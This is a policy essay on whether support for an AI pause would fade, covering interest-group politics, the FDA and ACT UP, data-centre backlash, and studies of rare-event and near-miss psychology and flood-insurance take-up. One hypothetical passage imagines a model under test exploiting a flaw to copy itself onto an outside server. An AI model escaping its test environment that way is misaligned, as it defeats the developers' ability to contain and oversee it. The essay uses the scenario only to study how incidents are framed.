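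Gustavsson (1980) makes clear in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's table classifies changes in policy. Lifting a pause is also a change, and it belongs in a different cell from imposing one. It would benefit a few companies and expose everyone to somewhat more risk, which makes it client politics, where the beneficiaries lobby and the public seldom notices. If so, a pause would be hard to start but comparatively easy to end.

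Legislators could offset this by how they write the law. If a pause has no expiry date, its opponents need a majority to repeal it, and its supporters need only enough votes to block repeal. If it expires every two years, the supporters have to rebuild their majority each time, probably with less public attention than before.

Whether an AI pause belongs in these cells is debatable, because its costs might reach far beyond the AI companies. AI shares make up so much of the stock market that a fall in their price would hit American workers' retirement accounts, as HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data* points out. Slower progress in medicine would affect nearly everyone. Costs spread that widely would make a pause a case of majoritarian politics.

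The benefits might also go to particular groups. A pause would protect the income of someone whose job a more capable model would take over, and it would give someone living beside a planned data centre quieter surroundings and perhaps cheaper electricity. Both have more reason to organise than a citizen who worries about extinction, and people near data centres have organised. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11% of the 2026 data-centre bills in American legislatures offered or increased incentives for building data centres, down from about 32% of the bills he had reviewed a year earlier. In November 2026, restrictions on data centres were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions, and voters approved nearly all of them, according to preliminary results in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.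 When four New Mexico legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December, the governor-elect had promised to order one on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

But most of these people want something narrower than a halt to more capable AI. If a data centre pays for its own power, discloses how much water it uses and hires local workers, its neighbours may stop objecting however capable its models are. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, asked Democrats in Congress for roughly that package the day after the election. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the sponsors in New Mexico, suspects that some of the moratorium's new supporters want to weaken the rules that follow it. People who fear for their jobs may remain supporters for longer, because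 cheaper electricity doesn't address that fear, though a government could offer them compensation.

DeLong repeats the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection to the whole table. Schuck asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is common, and an AI pause is a good example. A junior programmer can't tell whether the next model would take her job or double her pay, so she doesn't know whether a pause helps her until somebody persuades her one way or the other.

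### Are the lost benefits visible?

The idea that a pause undermines its own support assumes that people can see what they are giving up. Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist, argued in 1850 that they usually can't. In his story a shopkeeper's son breaks a window, and the neighbours console the father by saying that glaziers have to live too. They see the six francs that go to the glazier but overlook the shoemaker, who loses a sale because the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought shoes.

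A drug that nobody invents because of a pause is an unseen loss, like the shoes that Bastiat's shopkeeper can't buy because he has to replace a broken window. No factory closes, and no patient loses a treatment she already had. The catastrophe that the pause prevents is just as hard to see, so Bastiat's argument doesn't by itself favor either side.

Bastiat also discussed an army of 100,000 men. He accepted paying for it if the country needed it for security, but rejected the argument that it should be kept because the soldiers' spending supported wine merchants and arms makers. His example suggests how prevention can gain visible beneficiaries. A pause that employed thousands of inspectors and safety researchers would give them a personal reason to defend it, whether or not it was still needed.

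The debate on drug approval is about the same asymmetry. For an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, a catastrophe means approving something like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. DeLong, citing Wilson's book, says that it does not include the deaths of patients who might have been saved by a drug still awaiting approval. People can identify the children thalidomide harmed and blame the drug, but when a patient dies of her illness before a drug is approved, nobody can be certain that it would have helped.

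This is a reason to expect an AI pause to last. If an official certified that developers had met the conditions for resuming and an AI disaster soon followed, everyone could trace the mistake to her. If she kept the pause in place five years longer than necessary, no bereaved families would blame her. The argument is strongest for regulators who decide whether a condition has been met, and weaker for legislators, who answer for many other things.

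Wilson thought that officials fear ridicule almost as much as catastrophe. The American workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats than for any of its more important actions, because such a silly rule turns people who normally ignore the agency against it. A pause could attract similar ridicule. As governments lowered the computing threshold, enforcers might eventually penalise a university or a hospital over a model that nobody feared.

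### How AIDS patients became visible

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS forced the public to confront deaths caused by delays in drug approval. On October 11, 1988, activists from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) and allied groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts their number at about 1,500, while The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, written at the time, puts it at 1,000. The protesters shut the agency for the day and asked in a chant how many people it had killed. They wanted faster approval, access to drugs after the first small safety trials, and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo.

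The patients had diagnoses and drugs were already in trials, so they could say who was waiting and for which drugs. They also claimed to know more than the regulators and demanded that the agency include them as the experts.

The FDA had begun to loosen its rules before the protest. In 1987 it formalised an existing practice of giving experimental drugs to seriously ill patients under certain conditions, according to a journal article by Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim that Giddy quotes. Within ten days of the protest, the agency announced a faster approval procedure. In the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, Mathilde Krim of the American Foundation for AIDS Research called the proposals sound but complained that they came with little money. Congressman Henry Waxman pointed out that the agency's staff had shrunk from 8,000 to 7,200 under President Reagan. A year later,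 a "parallel track" gave some patients with no other options early access to drugs still in trials. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews. Reviews had taken 25 to 30 months, according to *A Revolutionary Partnership*, an account by the drug company Genentech.

It is hard to say how much of this the patients achieved, because drug companies and senior regulators also wanted lighter regulation. The Nation's report from 1988 already mentions a "Bush initiative" on drug approval, named after the vice president. A well-organised industry and a sympathetic group of patients were therefore pushing for similar changes. Critics in the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS, Industry, Congress Put FDA on a Fast Track* worried that the industry's fees would change whom the FDA felt accountable to. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*,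 a veteran of the protests still thinks the old FDA was too slow, but accuses some later patient groups of colluding with drug companies and trying to dismantle the agency. An AI developer that wanted a pause lifted would have good reason to look for similar allies.

Visible patients won exceptions and a quicker process, but the FDA still required trials. An AI pause under the same pressure might end up with an exemption for medical research. That exemption would be harder to contain than early access to one drug, because a model trained to do biology may be useful for many other things.

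### When a forgone benefit becomes visible

People in Bastiat's town would have noticed the missing shoes if a customer had been standing barefoot in the shop, a neighbour had owned a pair, somebody had taken the shoes off the shopkeeper's feet, or a market had put a daily price on the shoemaker's future earnings. Each of these conditions has a counterpart in an AI pause.

People with incurable diseases are easy to find, but it may be hard to connect their lack of treatment to an AI pause, because the drug they need might not have been discovered and the model that might discover it might not have been trained. The connection would be much easier to see if a developer had already announced a model with impressive medical results and the pause then blocked its release. A pause that started a month before such an announcement would leave fewer identifiable people waiting for the model than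 one that started a month after it.

**A rival already has the benefit.** If one company pauses alone, its customers can compare its product with a competitor's newer one within months. If the United States pauses alone, how soon Americans can make such a comparison depends on the country's lead over China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a domestic pause may be enough in the short term if the lead is large, but that a pause would have to include China if the lead is small. That argument is about security, but a lead would also delay political pressure to end the pause. With a one-year lead, Americans would have nothing to envy for about a year, and then each Chinese release would show them what they were missing. If those systems ran for years without a disaster, Americans would also have good reason to be less afraid. The paper also considers making other countries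 halt first or having everyone stop together, and either would postpone or remove the comparison.

At first, a pause that leaves existing models in use mostly avoids taking away something people already have. But those models would gradually fall behind new events and software. If the rules banned even small updates, users would experience the pause as a slow withdrawal. If governments switched off the chips to satisfy a rival, the withdrawal would be immediate.

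Share prices fall as soon as investors expect profits to arrive later, so a pause can impose losses on shareholders long before any customer misses the delayed product. Suppose investors expect a company's next model to earn $10 billion a year for ten years, starting a year from now, and discount future money at 10% a year. Those earnings are worth about $61 billion today. A three-year delay reduces that to about $46 billion, so shareholders lose about $15 billion on the day the government announces the pause. When AI shares fell in November 2026, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* named a possible data-centre slowdown from tougher regulation as one of several worries.

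This loss comes mostly at the beginning. If the pause then goes as investors expected, the share price should not keep falling, which doesn't fit the idea that discontent builds over years. Shareholders still have reason to press for an early end. In the example, a credible promise on the first day to cut the delay from three years to two would be worth about $4.6 billion to them.

A pause that leaves existing models in use spares the people who use AI but does little for those who invested in the next model. Elites would see losses well before most voters noticed any.

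### Voters, legislators, company leaders and investors

A voter casts one vote every few years, and it covers many issues, so she rarely has much reason to study any one of them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters were wary of AI before the 2026 midterms but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. Data centres may be an exception, since 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called them a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A typical voter has little reason to demand the repeal of a pause unless it takes something from her, but she may not punish a legislator who repeals it either. Research on disasters suggests that voters also give politicians little credit for preparedness.

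A legislator needs both votes and money, and how she weighs them depends on whether voters are watching. According to an Intercept analysis that HR NEWS describes, the two largest networks of AI political committees spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They cut back sharply once they saw how people felt about AI and data centres, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who used unease about data centres to help unseat Republican incumbents.

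Industry can have more success outside elections. A bill to regulate data centres in Washington State failed at the last moment in 2026, and its sponsor, Beth Doglio, blamed industry pressure. Five cities and six counties in the state had their own moratoria when Ford (2026) wrote *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?*

If legislators follow voters when an issue is prominent and donors when it is not, a pause could lose its majority just because attention fades. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since it consists of one election with a strong national swing to the Democrats and one sponsor's account of why her bill died.

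Campaign spending has also had mixed results. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and he lost his primary even though the safety-minded Public First spent $15 million supporting him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

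Legislators can also change their position quickly. Nathan Small, who chairs the New Mexico House's budget committee, was an early supporter of a huge data-centre campus in the south of the state. He now supports a moratorium because constituents complained about electricity prices and water. He might well return to his earlier position if the complaints stopped.

Company leaders face Olson's problem among themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that each actor gains from investment in safety but would rather others made it. A chief executive who pauses alone takes the whole loss while everyone shares the added safety, so she has reason to resume as soon as a rival seems likely to. She might prefer a law that binds every company, but the companies would still disagree about how long it should last, because a freeze protects the leader and the others need new models to catch up. Since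 there are only a few frontier developers, Olson's theory would predict some voluntary restraint, though less than they would all like.

Investors differ mainly in how long they can wait. A pension fund invested across the whole market would lose money on its AI shares, but it also has reason to want to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin its other holdings. A firm that borrowed to build data centres would owe interest every month of a pause, so its losses would grow with time. If existing models stayed in use, the firm might cover its payments by renting out its chips to run them. If it went bankrupt anyway, the creditors who took over its data centres would also want the pause lifted.

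## Controlled experiments on near misses, rare events and lost benefits

A creditor who lent money for a data centre would know every month what an AI pause was costing her, but most voters would not directly see either the cost or the danger. Their support would depend on how they weighed a disaster they had never seen and benefits they had never received. Psychologists have studied how people respond to both in controlled experiments, but the participants were choosing between gambles, imagining hurricanes or deciding whether to buy a video, and none of the experiments involved an actual AI pause.

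### Rare losses that people have to discover

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to find them out. Of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew an outcome from the option behind that button. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six choices, so 25 students from each group made each choice.

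One of the six choices resembles the decision to keep a pause. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes.

| Option with a rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
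| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Certain loss of 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
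| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled were more willing than those who read the odds to take a gamble whose rare outcome was bad, and less willing to take one whose rare outcome was good. The difference between the groups averaged 36 percentage points and was statistically significant in five of the six choices. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. The students who read the odds fit that account, but those who learned by sampling behaved as if they gave rare events too little weight.

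Part of the reason is that the students drew few samples. They typically clicked 15 times, about seven times per button, and seven draws miss a 10% event almost half the time. Of the 25 students who could have won 32 points with a 10% chance, 18 never saw the 32 come up. In the choice that resembles a pause, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied gambled, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

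Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that small samples might explain the whole result, because the students could have weighed what they saw correctly but seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that people underweight rare events even apart from this sampling error. The 13 students who saw the big loss at least as often as its odds implied slightly support Barron and Ursino. Most of them had probably seen it too often, since one loss in seven draws is already more than 10%, so they should have gambled less than the students who read the odds. They gambled slightly more, 46% against 36%, but 13 people are too few to settle the dispute.

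The dispute affects how much reminders could help sustain a pause. If people reason well from short records, telling them the true odds should correct their views. But nobody knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe, and even people who know the odds of a loss can become more willing to risk it over time. In a later experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they tended to choose the certain loss, but within five rounds the group preferred the gamble.

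### What people would sample during a pause

The students drew outcomes from the risky option itself, which nobody can do during a pause. In the experiment's terms, the years before a pause are draws from one button, unrestricted AI development, and the years after it begins are draws from another. A voter who treated them as one record would be making the forgetful voter's mistake. Hertwig and colleagues did not test whether people do this, because their students always knew which button they had pressed. So the experiment supports the view that people discount a disaster they have never seen, but it doesn't show that each quiet year of a pause makes them discount it further.

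Most people have learned about catastrophic AI risk from descriptions, such as expert warnings, and people tend to give too much weight to rare events they learn about this way. A pause enacted after a wave of warnings could therefore start with more support than its supporters' own estimates of the odds would justify, then lose some of it as people came to judge the risk from experience.

Voters also share a single history, while each student in the laboratory drew a separate sample. Some students saw the big loss at least as often as its odds implied and others saw it less often, so pooling their draws would have given them a fairly accurate picture. Voters can't correct each other this way about an event that happens to everyone at once. If unrestricted AI carried a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, there would be a 73% chance of getting through three years without one, and every voter would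 then have seen the same reassuring record.

The benefits of advanced AI can be rare events too. A model that discovers a cure for a common cancer would be a rare good outcome, like the 2.5% chance of winning 32 points that only 12% of the sampling students chose. People who have seen many model releases without such a cure may underestimate the chance that the next model will find one. Experience would then make AI seem less dangerous and also make a pause seem to give up less. People would not underestimate frequent, modest improvements in the same way, such as better coding tools, so they might mainly notice the smaller losses from a pause.

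People's choices in the experiment were also easy to change because the two options were nearly equal. The gamble had an expected loss of 3.2 and the alternative was a certain loss of 3, so slightly underweighting the big loss was enough to make the gamble attractive. Someone who supports a pause because she fears human extinction would have to underweight the danger far more before she stopped supporting it.

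### Near misses that count as successes

Uneventful years reassure people, and near-disasters can too. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but have more trouble learning from failures they escaped by chance.

They described two of their experiments in a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review* with Peter Madsen. In one, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped some checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version of the story, the craft worked. In a second, a design flaw caused a problem, and the craft could send back data only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place and the craft was lost. The manager in the second version got about as much credit as the one whose craft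 had no problem.

The other experiment was a game in which students drove a rover across Mars. A forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. According to Dillon and Tinsley's published materials, both groups of students saw the failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses, which said the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

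Both groups put the chance of wheel failure at 40%, so the students who drove on knew the risk as well as the others did but were more comfortable taking it. A careful student might have suspected that this figure was too high if the rover had survived three such storms, which would happen only 22% of the time at that risk, but she should then have given a lower figure when asked.

This makes polls about a pause harder to interpret. If support fell while people still thought AI was as dangerous as before, visible lost benefits would be the natural explanation. But the rover game suggests that people might also have grown comfortable with a danger they still acknowledged. Polls that measure only the perceived likelihood of a catastrophe would not detect that change.

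The same research group later found that people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*). This held for both the general public and people with a professional interest in risk. Experts and officials may therefore be as easily reassured by near misses as voters are, at least in household decisions.

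### How the same event can be told two ways

Dillon's *Close encounters* describes two ways people interpret a near miss. They can take the escape as proof that the system is resilient, or they can see a disaster that almost happened and conclude that the system is vulnerable. The facts may be identical in both cases.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested how near misses affect risk-taking, using stories about a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. People whose story emphasized how close the disaster had come were more likely to take precautions than those who read the reassuring version.

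Small changes in how an AI incident is described can make it sound reassuring or alarming, even when every statement is true. Suppose a model under test finds a flaw in its isolated environment and copies itself to an outside server, but the copy fails to run because the server is short of memory. The developer could report that nobody was harmed, that its staff found the copy within an hour, and that the model never operated outside its control. A campaigner could report that the isolation had failed and that only a cheap server had kept the model off the open internet.

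Most people would probably find the developer's account more natural. Dillon reports that a near miss without damage tends to make a hazard seem less threatening, while signs of harm make people feel vulnerable. A hurricane that just misses a town may leave fallen trees, but the trace of the AI incident would be a log file. The developer would also have a reason to credit its escape to skill. Tinsley and colleagues use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and they exclude disasters averted by last-minute heroics. Outsiders would often be unable to tell whether an AI company had escaped through luck or skill.

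Even an alarming account of a near miss may build less support for a pause than campaigners hope. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who read about a harmless near miss before a hurricane threat, people who read about one with obvious harm, and people who read about none. Those who read about the harmless near miss took fewer protective measures than either of the other groups. Those who read about harm seem to have been about as cautious as those who read about no near miss. Stressing how close a disaster came may therefore only cancel the reassurance, leaving people as worried as if the incident had never happened.

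In the 2015 paper, a harmless near miss left people's general appetite for risk unchanged but made them more optimistic, and the optimism accounted for their lower caution. Dillon thinks near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels without changing people's estimates of how likely it is, which fits the rover game. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) starts from a different explanation, that people ignore the general odds and focus on the details of the case. Repeating the odds might help if people are ignoring them, but probably won't if people know the odds and feel optimistic anyway.

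A pause would make near misses rarer, because developers would not be testing more capable systems. The remaining ones would come from existing models and from people breaking the rules. Suppose inspectors found an illegal training run a week before it finished. Telling the public that the inspectors caught it would be reassuring, and would also give people a good reason to keep the inspectors. If people heard instead that the inspectors almost missed it, they would be more alarmed, but they might decide that the pause doesn't work. With hurricanes, describing a near miss in the more alarming way makes people favour precautions. A pause is itself the precaution, so either description could weaken support for it.

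### How benefits change the perceived danger

Reminding people what AI could do may make them see a pause as a greater loss and AI as less risky. The evidence comes from a 2000 study in which Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson had students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described only the technology's benefits, as large or small, or only its risks, as high or low. Students who read that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks as lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. Students who read that the risks were high tended to see smaller benefits.

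The researchers called this the affect heuristic. On their account, people have a general good or bad feeling about a technology and use it to judge both the risks and the benefits, so anything that improves the feeling raises the judged benefits and lowers the judged risks. In another of their experiments, people who had to answer quickly linked low risk with high benefit more strongly, as one would expect if they relied on a feeling because they had no time to think.

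Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the main experiment with more than 1,500 participants and largely confirmed its results, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. If the same is true of AI, an opponent of a pause who describes the cures it is delaying would also make AI seem safer. A supporter who replied that most businesses would barely notice the pause would make it seem less of a sacrifice, but would not make AI seem dangerous again.

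The heuristic also links the two drivers of lost support even when nobody is campaigning. The voter in the earlier example, whose numbers are invented, supports a pause as long as her belief in the danger, multiplied by 9, exceeds the yearly benefit she thinks she is giving up. She begins 50% sure of the danger and values the benefit at 3, so she compares 4.5 with 3. She would still support the pause if only her belief fell to 40%, which makes the comparison 3.6 with 3, or if only her estimate of the benefit rose to 3.7, which makes it 4.5 with 3.7. But if a warmer feeling about AI causes both changes, she compares 3.6 with 3.7 and stops supporting the pause.

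However, the experiment's texts described benefits that a technology provides, while a campaign against a pause would describe benefits that a law is preventing. People who heard that a pause was delaying a cancer drug might be angry at the government and still think AI was dangerous. All three technologies in the experiment were also long established, so the students may have assumed that someone had already checked their safety. People would have little reason to assume that about an AI system that hasn't been built.

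### Costs that people overlook

In 2009, Shane Frederick and colleagues studied whether people consider other uses for their money when nobody reminds them. They asked people to imagine that they could buy an entertaining video for $14.99. When the other option was described only as not buying the video, 75% chose to buy it, compared with 55% when the description added that they would keep the $14.99 for other purchases.

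The two versions offer the same choice, since anyone who doesn't buy a video keeps her money. An option's opportunity cost is what a person gives up by choosing it, and Frederick and colleagues called the failure to think of it opportunity cost neglect. Their experiment shows the same neglect that Bastiat described in his story of the missing shoes.

Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög tested the idea on public policy in 2020 and found that people were less willing to fund public programmes when reminded that the money could be used for something else. A public programme is closer to a pause than a video is, because it would affect other people as well as the participants.

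The effect is probably smaller than the video example suggests. Persson, Tinghög and Adam Maguire later pooled several dozen experiments and found an average effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of voters supported a pause, a shift of that size would leave about 42% in favour. That would end a narrow majority but make little difference to a pause that three quarters of the public wanted.

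Opportunity cost neglect is a reason to doubt that people would keep thinking about the cures and products they gave up during a pause. In these experiments, people overlooked even the simplest alternative use of their money until somebody mentioned it, and the benefits of an AI model that nobody has trained are much harder to think of than another use for $14.99. Without reminders, many people would probably ignore most of the benefits lost to a pause. A poll that doesn't mention those losses may find more support for a pause than would remain after a month of advertising about them.

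Once somebody mentions the benefits lost to a pause, both effects would tend to weaken support for it. People would start to count benefits they had been ignoring and, if the affect heuristic applies, would also find AI less threatening. Much would then depend on how often people heard about the lost benefits, and AI companies would have the money and the motive to keep mentioning them. Foreign AI releases would also remind people of them, even if the companies spent nothing.

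When people vote on whether to start a pause, they are likely to overlook the AI they would otherwise have had. In a vote on repeal, opponents of the pause will describe the new models and medicines that would follow, and voters are more likely to overlook the additional years of safety research. Supporters could remind voters of those years, as Frederick and colleagues reminded shoppers of their money. Nobody in these experiments had to choose whether to give up a protection that was already in place, so it is a guess that the reminder would work equally well.

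### From a participant to a legislature

The stakes in these experiments were tiny or imaginary. Students in the Haifa study received $4.50 for coming and 2 cents for each point, so the disaster that most of the sampling group risked would have cost each of them 64 cents. The hurricane and spacecraft studies used stories, and the shoppers were imagining a purchase. People might gather more information and reason more carefully about their own survival, but they might not, since a single voter has so little influence on whether a pause continues.

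A bigger difference is that a participant reads one reminder and answers within minutes, whereas a voter might hear the same argument for five years. Repetition could strengthen the argument's effect or make people stop listening, and voters would also hear replies to it. A survey experiment on AI that gives people one message in one sitting would have the same problem.

Legislators learn about risks differently from most voters. A member of a committee on AI reads briefings and hears expert testimony, so she is more like the students who read the odds than those who clicked buttons. She might therefore give a rare catastrophe more weight than her constituents do. But lobbyists would also regularly remind her of the benefits lost to the pause, which voters might ignore. The experiments can't show which influence on her would be stronger.

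Legislators also have to decide together, and they may have drawn opposite lessons from the same incident. Dillon notes that people's precautions depend partly on what their neighbours do. She asks which interpretation would prevail in a group where some members saw a near miss as proof of resilience and others saw it as a warning, but leaves the question to future research.

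## What people did after disasters and after successful prevention

Every year, millions of American households decide whether to buy flood insurance, which cost an average of $593 annually in 2010. The choice resembles the laboratory gambles, except that their own homes are at stake. The federal government runs the insurance programme and keeps records, so economists can see how long a disaster makes people more careful.

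Records like these are good evidence about fading attention, because they cover years of real decisions. They are weaker evidence about visible losses, because insurance costs a household a few hundred dollars and nobody advertises to it what else that money could have bought.

### Flood insurance after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) tracks flood insurance policies per person in more than 10,000 American communities from 1990 to 2007. It compares each year before and after a major flood with the year just before the flood, controlling for each community's fixed features, such as its geography, and for anything that affected its whole state in a given year. A flood counts as major if the president declared a disaster and the community claimed federal money for damage.

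Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies showed no trend. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its starting level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. When another flood hit the same community, the number rose and fell in the same way.

Prices don't explain the pattern, because the programme sets its rates nationally and doesn't charge a household more after a flood. Legal requirements to buy insurance don't explain it either, since about 97% of the households with insurance bought it by choice. Floods with above-median costs per person raised insurance buying no more than other floods did.

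Communities that stayed dry also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded one. Their take-up rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities, and stayed higher for about six years. Local stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere did. Dry towns far from the flooding responded as strongly as those nearby. People did not respond more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own.

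An AI accident in another country might therefore revive some support for a pause at home, provided the news covered it heavily. But people might not ask whether the accident involved the kind of system that the pause restricts. A fatal self-driving car crash could revive as much support as a laboratory losing control of a new model, although only the second has much to do with a halt on training.

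Gallagher measured how long a scare lasts, not how long underlying concern lasts. Insurance fell back to its pre-flood level but no further. If support for an AI pause faded the same way, whether the pause survived would depend on how much support it had before the incident that got it passed. If an incident raised support from 55% to 65%, a return to about 55% would still leave a majority in favor. If support had instead risen from 45% to 55%, the pause would lose its majority well before the scare had completely worn off.

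### Forgetting or rational learning?

Households could buy more insurance after a flood and less after dry years without forgetting anything, because a flood is evidence that floods are likely and dry years are evidence that they are not. Gallagher tested whether careful learning of this kind could produce the pattern he had found.

A household that uses the whole record would estimate the yearly chance of a flood as

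(F + a) / (N + a + b)

where F is the number of past floods, N is the number of years on record, and a and b express what the household believed before it looked at the record. To see how this works, leave a and b aside and suppose the record is 50 years long. A flood in year 51 raises the estimate by 1/51, or 2.0 percentage points, above what it would have been if that year had been dry. Nine years later the difference is 1/60, or 1.7 points. This household reacts mildly to the flood and then stays almost as worried as it was just afterwards.

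Gallagher's alternative gives older years less weight. A year that is k years old counts as δ^k of a year, where δ is below 1. If δ is 0.8 (an invented value), the household's record is equivalent to about five full years, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5. A new flood then raises the household's estimate by 20 percentage points, but only 2.7 points of that increase remain nine years later.

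Gallagher applied both versions to the flood histories of American counties since 1958. The version with the full record predicted too small a rise in insurance and too slow a fall. Whenever any version fitted the data acceptably, households discounted older years in the one that fitted best. Gallagher notes that Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic would also produce the pattern, even without any learning.

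However, his data cover communities, not households, so he can't tell whether the same people forgot or new people moved in. In another version of his model, households considered only the floods since they arrived. It replaced 5.5% of residents each year, the average migration rate in his data. This version could often match the pattern without anyone discounting floods they had lived through. The direct evidence on moving is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed near its raised level in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few.

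People seem to learn better from events that happen close together. Gallagher contrasts his results with an earlier study of house prices near a cluster of cancer cases, in which the full-record model did fit. He points out that the cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas past floods are spread over several decades.

The hypothetical voter who forgot that a pause was in force took the quiet years as evidence that AI was safe. Discounting would affect even a voter who remembers the pause and isn't reassured by quiet years. Each year, she would give less weight to the incident that persuaded her.

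Turnover may matter even more for elites than for households. With 5.5% turnover a year, 43% of a community's residents would be new after ten years. In that time the United States would almost certainly change its president, and many legislators, officials and company leaders would leave their posts. The leaders who remember why a pause began could therefore be replaced even if none of them forgot the reasons.

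### How long households keep their insurance

In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012), Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther followed individual policies, which Gallagher could not do. They used the programme's entire portfolio from 2001 to 2009 and found that half of new customers typically left within two to four years.

Of the 841,000 insurance policies households took out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. About three in ten of the remaining customers left in each of the first two years, but only about one in ten left in the eighth. The least committed people seem to leave first, as the half-convinced voters did in the earlier example. Households in high-risk zones dropped their insurance about as quickly as households elsewhere, even though many there were legally required to have it.

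Moving house explains some of this, because a policy ends when its holder leaves. But the median American had lived in the same home for five to six years, longer than most policies lasted. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also mention tight household budgets, short memories and difficulty with small probabilities.

The number of flood insurance policies rose by 14.3% in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, compared with between 0% and 4% in the other years. Of the policies that households took out in 2006, 48% lasted at least three years, compared with 57%, 55% and 53% of those from 2003, 2004 and 2005. The third year after 2006 fell in a recession, which may account for part of the gap, but the people who bought insurance after Katrina were clearly not unusually likely to keep it.

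Flood damage had mixed effects on whether customers kept their insurance. Those who made a small claim in their first year kept it longer than those who made none, perhaps because they had seen it pay out. Those who made a very large claim, above 75% of their policy's limit, dropped it sooner. Some of their houses were probably uninhabitable, and some customers may have thought that a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first.

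Reminders may have helped for a while. Policies from 2003 to 2006 lasted longer than those from the two years before, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues think the likely reason was a government advertising campaign launched in 2004. Policies from 2007 did not last as long.

Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, gives a more encouraging figure, reporting that close to 30% of the policies in force in 2012 had been in place for over six years. The two results are compatible because a snapshot of current customers includes many loyal ones and leaves out those who have already dropped their policies. Similarly, a survey of an AI pause campaign's members in its eighth year would find mostly committed people and would not show how many had left.

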